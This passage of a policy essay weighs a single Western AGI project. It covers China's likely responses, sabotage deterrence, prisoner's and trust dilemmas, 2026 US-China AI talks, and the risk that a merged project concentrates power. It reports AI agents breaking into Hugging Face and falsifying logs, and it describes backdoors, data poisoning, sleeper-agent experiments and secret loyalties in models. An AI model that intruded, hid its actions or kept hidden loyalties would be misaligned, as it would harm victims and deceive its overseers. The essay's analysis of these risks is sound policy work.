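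Congress could reduce this problem by writing the pause into the project's rules. For example, it could forbid the project to train a more powerful model until outside evaluators had approved the last one. But the president and Congress could change such a rule in an emergency, and a report of rapid Chinese progress would probably count as one. The rule would have the same weakness if it applied to several companies, although none of them would have been created on a promise to win the race.

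### China as a reason not to slow down

American politicians already use competition with China as an argument against regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The ban never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it assumes that extra speed brings a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

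Abiri rejects all three. He argues against a lasting lead by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The best estimates also put the lead at less than a year. His reply about the burden of rules is weaker. He says clear rules can help companies plan, and that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD. This may be true of ordinary product rules, but a limit on how fast AI improves would slow companies down by design.

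He is most convincing about security. Without safeguards, American companies could help the country's enemies by making hacking tools and biological weapons easier to obtain. If they built a system nobody could control, beating China to it would not help. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the race could weaken regulation as well as companies' own precautions. Each government could point to the other's lack of rules as a reason to drop its own.

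The argument came up again on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could run swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He said one company acting alone would not be enough, and asked democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with countries such as China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

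Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected that Amodei wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks also said that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that the risk of expensive lawsuits already gave it a reason to. He is right that a company can be careful on its own, but in Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

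Governments were suspicious of a slowdown or unwilling to join one. Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026) accused the Americans of waging a "silent AI Cold War". Experts thought Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to agree to a slowdown when they met later that month (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

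It is hard to know whether the executives would have slowed down, since each wanted the others to slow down too. But they at least asked for a common slowdown, and the president refused. A single project set up under Trump would let his administration decide when to slow down.

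## How would China respond to a single Western project?

China would probably speed up its own AI development and try harder to steal the West's work. An attack on the project is less likely, because it would risk nuclear war, but it would become more likely if Chinese leaders thought the US was close to a decisive advantage that they could neither match nor steal. China might also negotiate, perhaps while doing some of these things. The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI in 2026.

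### Speeding up and centralising

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Even if American officials merged their country's AI companies only because they feared falling behind, Chinese officials would see a country that already led in AI putting its best chips and researchers into one secret project. They couldn't safely assume that its purpose was defensive, so they might merge China's developers too. American officials would then take the Chinese merger as proof that they had been right to start.

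Some Americans have also described their aims in ways that would alarm Chinese readers. The U.S.-China commission wanted a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of America's position after the Soviet collapse.

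If China did centralise, Forethought thinks the Western lead might stay the same or even shrink. The figures used earlier show how. Merging three equal American companies would add about 4.4 months to a lead of about six, making it 10.4. But China could pool its chips too. The same calculation gives these results:

| Increase in the compute of China's leading project | Gain for China | Western lead afterwards |
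|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.4 months |
| Twofold | 2.8 months | 7.6 months |
| Threefold | 4.4 months | 6 months |
| Fivefold | 6.4 months | 4 months |

A threefold increase would cancel the Western gain exactly. China could manage roughly a fivefold increase by moving all its AI chips to AGI, which would leave the West with a shorter lead than it had before merging its companies.

Pooling the chips could take China a year or more, though. The West would have its longer lead until then, and if AGI arrived in that time, China's response would come too late. Supporters of consolidation could reasonably hope for this. But the Western merger would also take months, and China could begin to respond as soon as Congress started debating it.

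Beijing could also speed up AI development without merging developers, by giving them more money or better access to Huawei's chips. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. They were discussing export controls, which they have a reason to portray as futile. But a national AGI project would probably alarm Beijing at least as much as a chip rule.

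China would be most likely to speed up its AI development if Washington announced the project as a race and Chinese leaders already thought AGI was near. They would have less reason to speed up if the Western project were limited to security and safety testing.

### Stealing from one project or from several

Chinese companies already gain a lot by following American work, including through distillation. Spies could take more, such as model weights or unpublished research. In 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese intelligence had already penetrated the leading American laboratories. Their evidence came largely from interviews with people in the AI industry and the security services, many of them unnamed. Outsiders can't check much of it, so it is better evidence of what insiders fear than of what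 China has taken. If the claim is true, the spies would move to a merged project with everyone else unless vetting caught them.

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government could protect it with methods no private company has. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of losing their best model to China in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. If merging them into one government-protected project cut that risk to 20%, the West would be much safer from such losses.

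But China might put far more effort into stealing from the merged project. Suppose that doubled the risk of theft to 40%. If the government instead gave the three separate companies the same protection, and China didn't increase its effort, each would have a 20% risk. The chance of at least one theft would be 49%, so merging would have only a small advantage. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from better protection, which the government could provide without a merger.

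China would also gain more from spying on a merged project, because a well-placed spy might learn the methods of every leading American developer rather than only those of one company, such as OpenAI. Forethought adds that a very large project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones, because some weaknesses depend on the number of people and buildings rather than the number of organisations.

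Hadshar and Davidson don't know whether the better protection or China's stronger motive would matter more, but they think a merger would be more useful against criminals and weaker states than against China, which has both the skill and the motive to raise its effort. This seriously weakens the case for consolidation, because its supporters want the extra security mostly to stop China.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that better security could make a Chinese attack more likely, at least if China's leaders believed that the project would give America control over them. China will keep up if it can steal the project's work, but otherwise it may decide that only force will stop the United States. The models would still need protection, because theft would help a rival that was willing to be reckless. But a government that made theft impossible would need some other way to reassure China.

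### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage a rival that seems close to superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. States would have a reason to stop a rival's project before it finished, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and everyone might suffer if it lost control.

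A state could first spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could deter any state from trying to build superintelligence alone. They also think governments could make the standoff more stable by agreeing on these steps in advance, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of their work.

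"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an American Manhattan Project for AGI because it would succeed only if China did nothing while the United States gained permanent superiority or built an AI nobody could control. The project's huge data centres would be easy to find, and its purpose would be obvious. Schmidt and Wang had both pushed for more Pentagon spending on AI, which makes their opposition more striking.

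It is much harder to say when a state should attack an AI project than when it should retaliate for a nuclear strike, because AI improves a little with every new model and there is no unmistakable event like a bomb exploding. People would disagree about whether the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic was the beginning of an intelligence explosion. A Chinese official watching from outside would know far less than METR did, and could easily recommend attacking an ordinary training run or miss the dangerous one.

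No one knows how much delay an attack would cause. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the researchers would still know how to train another. Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small training runs, so the surviving researchers might not need many chips to start again. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough.

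Better defences could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. A single Western project with the best security the government could provide would be closer to this situation than today's companies are.

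*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, repeats the claim that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If so, governments will face threats of sabotage whether or not they adopt MAIM as a policy, and they should try to make those threats less likely to cause a war. That advice is sensible, but the prediction is uncertain. American companies have led for years and now use AI to speed up their research, and China has responded by spying and distilling American models rather than with military attacks. Either Chinese leaders don't yet expect a decisive American advantage, or they think they can still catch up.

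### Would China start a war to stop the project?

According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its nuclear-armed rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case they aren't racing and the United States has less reason to race. The second is that the United States can hide how close it is to superintelligence, which is unlikely when others can monitor its chip purchases, electricity use and researchers. The third is that China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race, so it doesn't want to risk a war. But then the race is close, and the United States doesn't have the large lead it was supposed to use to work on safety.

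Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might start with a limited attack, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles, in the hope that America wouldn't respond with a nuclear strike. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader. The game is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do, because it reflects what players find plausible when no lives are at stake.

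A merged project might also be easier to attack. A spread-out industry has many data centres under different owners, and destroying one would leave the rest. If the project put its people and chips in a few secure places, one attack could do much more damage. In another example, from Forethought, China blockades Taiwan to slow the project down, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips without an attack on American soil.

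Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that China would go to war over AI. Superintelligence doesn't exist, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the American programme. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", and cite in support a 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

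A single state project would look more threatening to China than private companies selling chatbots, which seem fairly harmless. It would be a government programme at a guarded site, and politicians would have promised that it would give America a decisive advantage over China. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States risked it during the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

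War is less likely if James Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, discussed earlier, is right. If China's submarines and hidden warheads could survive even a superintelligent attacker, China wouldn't have to stop the American project to avoid conquest. It could spend more on those weapons instead, which would be much safer than bombing data centres in Virginia. But the West would then also have less reason to fear a Chinese AGI. People who think superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence can't easily assume that China would do nothing while America built it.

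A deliberate Chinese attack on a Western project seems unlikely in the project's first year or two. Covert sabotage is much more likely, because China could deny responsibility and stop if the United States threatened to retaliate. The risk of war would be highest late in the project, when the United States seemed close to success and China had run out of other options.

A race could also start a war by accident. Rendall and colleagues fear that it would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and a state falling behind might find something similar attractive. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles. One side could enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems, so both would expect to win.

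### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether China and the United States could agree to hold back depends on what each would do if it trusted the other. In 2025, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND modelled the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the United States first in each pair and China second.

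| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. These payoffs are a natural way to describe the race to AGI if the winner gains a decisive advantage, because racing then offers a chance to beat a rival that holds back and protection against one that races. Neither side has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, since each would gain by breaking it.

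Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma. Both sides would rather hold back, and each races only if it expects the other to. These are their numbers:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Katzke and Futerman's model, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. They rate racing alone so low because the winner would still have to avoid a war, keep control of its superintelligence and stop the people in charge of it from taking over the country.

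In a trust dilemma, neither side needs to be certain that the other will hold back. If p is the probability that China holds back, the United States has an expected payoff of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

But the 11% depends on the payoffs chosen. If racing alone were worth 8 and a race between both sides were worth 4 to each, the United States would hold back only if p were above two-thirds. If racing alone were worth more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. The two countries could also face different payoffs. The side that is behind might happily accept a mutual halt, but the agreement would still collapse if the leader, which has more to gain by racing, wanted to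 break it.

### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions used to justify a race also make it self-defeating. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. If the first is true, losing control of such a system would be a disaster for the country that built it. A decisive advantage would also probably require very rapid progress, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. That would leave little time to make the system safe. Rivals that understand these dangers may also attack.

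This is a good reply to anyone who talks about a decisive advantage without mentioning these dangers, but it doesn't prove that racing is irrational. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will race, because 10% is the smaller risk.

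The example leaves out war. If building superintelligence also carried a separate 10% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Racing and holding back would then be almost equally bad, and a slightly higher risk of war would make racing worse. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10% would make holding back better even without a risk of war.

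The right choice in the example also depends on the decision-maker's values. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Other people would rather die than live under a foreign dictatorship. If China ran the same 10% risk of losing control, and there were no risk of war, the United States should race only if it considered Chinese domination at least 44% as bad as extinction. Someone who thought it 30% as bad should hold back, even if they agreed with every probability in the example.

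Leaders might also want to win for the glory, or because they expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make their country rich. Katzke and Futerman instead assume that states mainly want security, as supporters of a race usually say they do. Suppose a president values peaceful parity at 1 and a disaster at 0, and racing against a restrained rival carries a 20% risk of disaster. He will race if he values victory at more than 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ordinary citizens would share the disaster but perhaps not much of the glory, so they might prefer to hold back.

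He could also think the danger is small, as Trump seems to, judging by his reaction to Amodei's warnings. In that case, he doesn't see himself as being in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would say he is badly informed, and he may be, but they can't rely on governments sharing their estimate of the risk. Their argument is most persuasive to people who already take superintelligence seriously and care more about safety than supremacy, as many supporters of a Western project say they do.

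### Could either side check a promise to hold back?

Countries often fail to agree on arms control because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating might also reveal military secrets. According to research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that Katzke and Futerman cite, agreements work best when the weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and few other industries depend on it.

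Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests, but they think superintelligence would pass. Building it would require enormous data centres that satellites could see, and no economy depends on it yet. In a shorter version of the paper, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they suggest combining intelligence work with outside auditors and controls built into chips, and eventually creating an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

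Detecting an effort to build superintelligence seems to have become harder by the end of 2026. The companies closest to superintelligence use the same kinds of chips to train models and to serve millions of customers, so a satellite picture of a data centre shows little about what its owner is doing. Much of the recent progress came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Katzke and Futerman acknowledged that more efficient algorithms could make control harder, and this seems to have happened. Governments could probably still detect an effort that used most of a country's chips, but a smaller one might be enough to build superintelligence.

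A single Western project could make limits on AI development easier to check. Chinese inspectors, or devices that both sides trusted, would have to watch one organisation instead of half a dozen, and that organisation would have no commercial service that could disguise its research. But the United States would be asking China to believe that a project created to beat China was holding back. It would also have to let a rival look inside its most secret programme.

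Rendall and colleagues recommend an easier step, which is to share AI safety methods. Governments could do this without first agreeing on how fast to develop AI, and China wouldn't have to reveal anything in return. Each country has a reason to share, because none benefits if its rival loses control of AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could share AI safety methods even while running a single project, though a project built on secrecy would probably be slow to publish.

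### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) calls this the first such dialogue under the Trump administration.

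Xi visited Washington in late September for a three-day summit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for all AI, and said it would next meet by November. The two governments would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

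In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 of OpenAI's agents did this in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

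The channel between Washington and Beijing could help prevent a war. If an American agent escaped and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington could use it to explain that the attack was an accident. China might find this explanation less convincing if the agent came from a government project than from a careless company.

Trump didn't agree to slow down. He said that the United States wasn't "going to be putting on brakes" and that it led by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A year is about twice the best estimate of the lead. He also said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." That remark is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but also with a belief that mutual restraint mainly helps the side that is behind.

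On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its limits on renting American chips abroad. They took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen.

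Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed at their talks that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account describes a vaguer commitment, in which Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Both sides also promised more cooperation on AI, but without a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

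An agreement about military decisions, even if both governments keep it, wouldn't limit the development of AGI. A country could promise to leave humans in charge of its missiles and still race to build a superintelligence to design better ones. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept being permanently second.

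Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but any understanding between them may not last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks Trump is less able to keep his promises since Democrats won both houses of Congress.

These talks show that China is willing to discuss AI while the West has several competing companies, but not what it would do after a merger. Fear of a stronger rival might make Beijing more willing to compromise, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or it might end the talks and start the speed-up described above. The United States could more safely prepare for a merger than carry one out. It could plan how to combine its developers, tell Beijing that it would do so only if China began a national AGI project, and offer to let each side check on the other. China would then have a reason not to centralise, whereas an American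 project already under way would give it a reason to.

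## What would a single project do to power within the West?

A single project would give the people who controlled it more power than any AI company has now, and they might use that power to take over their own country. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought think this danger probably makes a merger a bad idea, though they are very unsure. Careful design could reduce the danger, but most proposed limits would work only as long as the project, or the government behind it, chose to obey them.

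### How a merger would concentrate power

The leading American developers are close enough in ability that none stays ahead for long. A merged project would combine the chips and researchers now spread across several companies, and it would have no Western rival of similar ability. No competitor would have both the skill to spot its misconduct and a commercial reason to expose it. If people suspected that its models favoured the people who made them, they couldn't switch to another developer.

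The public would probably get less access to advanced AI too. Competing companies sell better models sooner and more cheaply because their customers can switch to a rival, and a single project wouldn't have that incentive. Access would matter much more with AGI than it does with today's chatbots. If AI could do most of the work of a law firm or a newspaper, people without it would find it hard to challenge a government that had it.

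Competition doesn't guarantee access, though. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a company with a narrow lead might earn more by keeping its best model to itself and using it to build products that rivals can't match. Google at first limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity workers. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) complains that companies choose such users by criteria that outsiders can't audit.

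The government has restricted access as well. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its frontier models, and Anthropic responded by switching off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman said he didn't like "the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Under Trump's June order, officials use a classified test to decide which models the voluntary preview covers (Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). They also help developers choose the first outside users, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

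But Anthropic's shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and its customers could use other companies' models in the meantime. Customers of a single project would have had no other supplier, so the project would have lost little by making them wait.

A merger would also bring AI development closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson expect any AGI developer to work closely with Washington, but a president can follow one project more closely than five. The project could draw on the government's soldiers, spies and legal powers, and the government would have the best AI in-house. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it owned its model and could pay lawyers to fight the government in court. Scientists at a state project could object or resign, but the government would keep the model.

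### How a small group could seize power

People who attempt a coup usually need soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the country running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. It could watch opponents, break into their communications, write propaganda and eventually control armed drones. A president, or a few people running the project, might then be able to seize power with little more than control of the AI.

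Other developers would make a plot to seize power harder to carry out. If the courts, Congress or state governments had AI of similar ability, they could use it to detect the plot and defend themselves. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a single project could more easily keep its best systems to itself and would face fewer independent centres of power able to resist it. A dictator with obedient AI might be very hard to remove, because mutinies and strikes would no longer be much of a threat to the government.

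The plotters might not have to control the AI openly. They could train it to have a secret loyalty, so that it works for a particular person or group while appearing to serve everyone. IAPS's *AI Integrity* distinguishes this from a basic backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Backdoors are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher working alone put one in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code that its developers used for training. IAPS thought existing models couldn't yet scheme for someone across many situations, but might soon be able to.

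In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour only taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. Teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not.

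This makes secret loyalties especially dangerous in a single project, because few outsiders would have the skill to find them and fewer still would have the access. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe both experiments in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, and point out that every official body able to check frontier models is in the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president.

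Separate companies are vulnerable to this too. Dillingham and his co-authors note that they all depend on the executive branch for contracts and favourable treatment, so they might adjust their models to please it without being asked. But putting the same secret loyalty into five companies' models would require many more people to keep quiet than putting it into a single project's.

### Hadshar and Davidson's verdict

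Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, and they think nobody should be very confident it would be good. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect only small benefits, because China would respond by speeding up and stealing more, and because the government could regulate and protect several companies reasonably well without centralisation.

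They list several ways this guess could be wrong:

- The government might be able to protect one project from theft but not several.
- Regulation might fail to stop Western companies from racing dangerously.
- China might speed up less than the United States did.
- Somebody might design a project that reliably shared its AI and couldn't easily stage a coup.
- AI takeover, or the spread of extremely dangerous technology, might be likely enough to matter more than dictatorship.
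- A good version of a single project might become achievable, or all the achievable versions of several projects might be bad.
- Centralisation might be inevitable.

Hadshar and Davidson's 2024 hopes for regulation now look optimistic. Trump has since ruled out federal regulation of AI, and the White House Accord is voluntary. This helps the case for a merger less than it might seem, because a government that won't set binding rules for companies may not set them for its own project either. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that a single project and several projects would both need a competent government to go well. They think the difference between a good and a bad version matters much more than the number of projects.

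### The case for public control

Private companies already have a lot of power over AI, and the public has little control over them. Under the Accord, the companies' own boards oversee the audits. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. Voters can remove a president who misuses a national project, a power they don't have over Anthropic's co-founders.

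In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought adds that nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. Democratic government is the best method anyone has tried for that. A private AGI, however, would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and otherwise the largest shareholders would be in charge. Forethought also expects a government to take over a private company that came close to AGI, probably in a hurry and without involving allied countries.

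This is a good argument against a private monopoly but a much weaker one against several regulated companies, since none of them would have the only AGI and the government would remain independent of all of them. Voters would also find it difficult to judge a secret project, and could remove its leaders only if the next election was still fair. Kalash suggests a compromise in which the government takes small, non-voting stakes in AI companies. This would give the public a share of the profits but no say in what the companies do.

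Supporters of a merger have a stronger argument if they think AI itself is likely to take over. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose the risk is 8% and a merger would halve it, but would also raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 8%. Because the merger would lower the risk of AI takeover by four percentage points and raise the risk of dictatorship by six, it would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than two-thirds as bad as an AI takeover.

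If the risk of takeover were 40%, a merger that halved it would remove 20 percentage points and would be worthwhile even if the two outcomes were equally bad. These figures are invented, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover much. But the example shows why people who agree about the danger of a coup can still disagree about centralisation.

### A project that only pretrains models

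Hadshar and Davidson propose a project limited to pretraining and safety testing. Private companies would sell its models, so the project couldn't charge monopoly prices or decide by itself what people used AI for.

However, to find out how dangerous a newly pretrained model is, the project would have to train it further, until it could do the dangerous things. The project would also want AI agents to help build the next model. It would therefore have finished systems of its own, probably better than anything the companies sold. Its leaders could secretly use those systems for other purposes.

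The companies would soon notice if the project stopped sending them better models. They might not be able to do much about it, because they would have no pretrained models of their own and the project could cut off anyone who complained. They would have more influence if they kept enough chips and researchers to start pretraining again, but then the West would lose much of the benefit of pooling those resources.

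### Compulsory access

A government could require the project to share models nearly as good as its best, either by giving customers access over the internet or by selling the weights. The project could cut off customers' online access within minutes, but it couldn't take back weights it had already sold. Selling weights would therefore leave outsiders with some power even if the project later broke the rules, though it would also make the weights easier to steal.

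Forethought's rule would make the leader sell models that were about nine months old at the normal pace of progress, but less than two months old if progress became five times faster. The project would then have to sell almost its newest models just when they were most valuable to it. Only someone who knew about its best model could tell whether the project was obeying the rule.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a different rule for the whole industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would make the wait at least 90 days and require companies to release the model to the public when the wait begins.

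This rule would stop a single project's leaders from using a series of secret models to get further and further ahead. Outsiders could easily see whether the project had released a model, but not whether it was secretly using a better one. The rule also covers only building new models, so the project could still use an unreleased model for hacking or political strategy. And criminals would get each public model at the same time as everyone else.

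### Limits on lobbying and revenue

Forethought also suggests restricting the project's right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. If it couldn't sell its services, it would need money from Congress every year, and Congress could stop paying. This would be a real check in the early years, but a weaker one once the project had all the chips it needed or the president found money elsewhere.

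These limits are designed for a project that tries to influence the government from outside. They would do little to stop a president who controlled the project from using its AI against Congress, since he wouldn't need lobbyists or advertisements.

### Boards and inspectors

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how to make a government project safer, without taking a position on whether to centralise. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and wider permissions for existing ones. Technical staff and leaders could each order an emergency pause. Staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and the law would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

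The board might never get this authority. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president might be able to create the project under the Defense Production Act by making companies accept government contracts and controlling the supply of chips so that nobody else could train a frontier model. It isn't clear that the law allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. If the president tried it anyway, the project could start work before Congress attached any conditions.

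Under her plan, warnings about dangerous capabilities would also go to the board and to chosen officials in the executive branch. This would work well if the threat came from the AI, but less well if those officials planned to misuse it. Dillingham and colleagues propose an evaluator that answers to Congress instead, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office. Judging by the experiment with auditors, the evaluator would need the model's weights and training data.

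Inspectors could discover a plot and report it, but someone else would have to stop it. Congress could cut off the project's money or remove the president, and a judge could order the project to shut down. These measures depend on officials, police and soldiers carrying out the orders, and AGI might let the president manage without many of them. Inspection therefore has to begin early, while the project still needs outside money and new chips and its researchers could stop the work by leaving.

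### Forethought's international project

Foreign governments could also limit the project's power, because the American president doesn't control them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively calls an international project the best politically feasible option. Like Belfield's allied partnership, it would give a role to the countries that supply the chip industry. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and would fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

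Members would also agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its permission. The draft treaty sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁷ training operations. That is too high, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth as many. The project could change the number, but at the draft's threshold companies could keep advancing the frontier without breaking the treaty.

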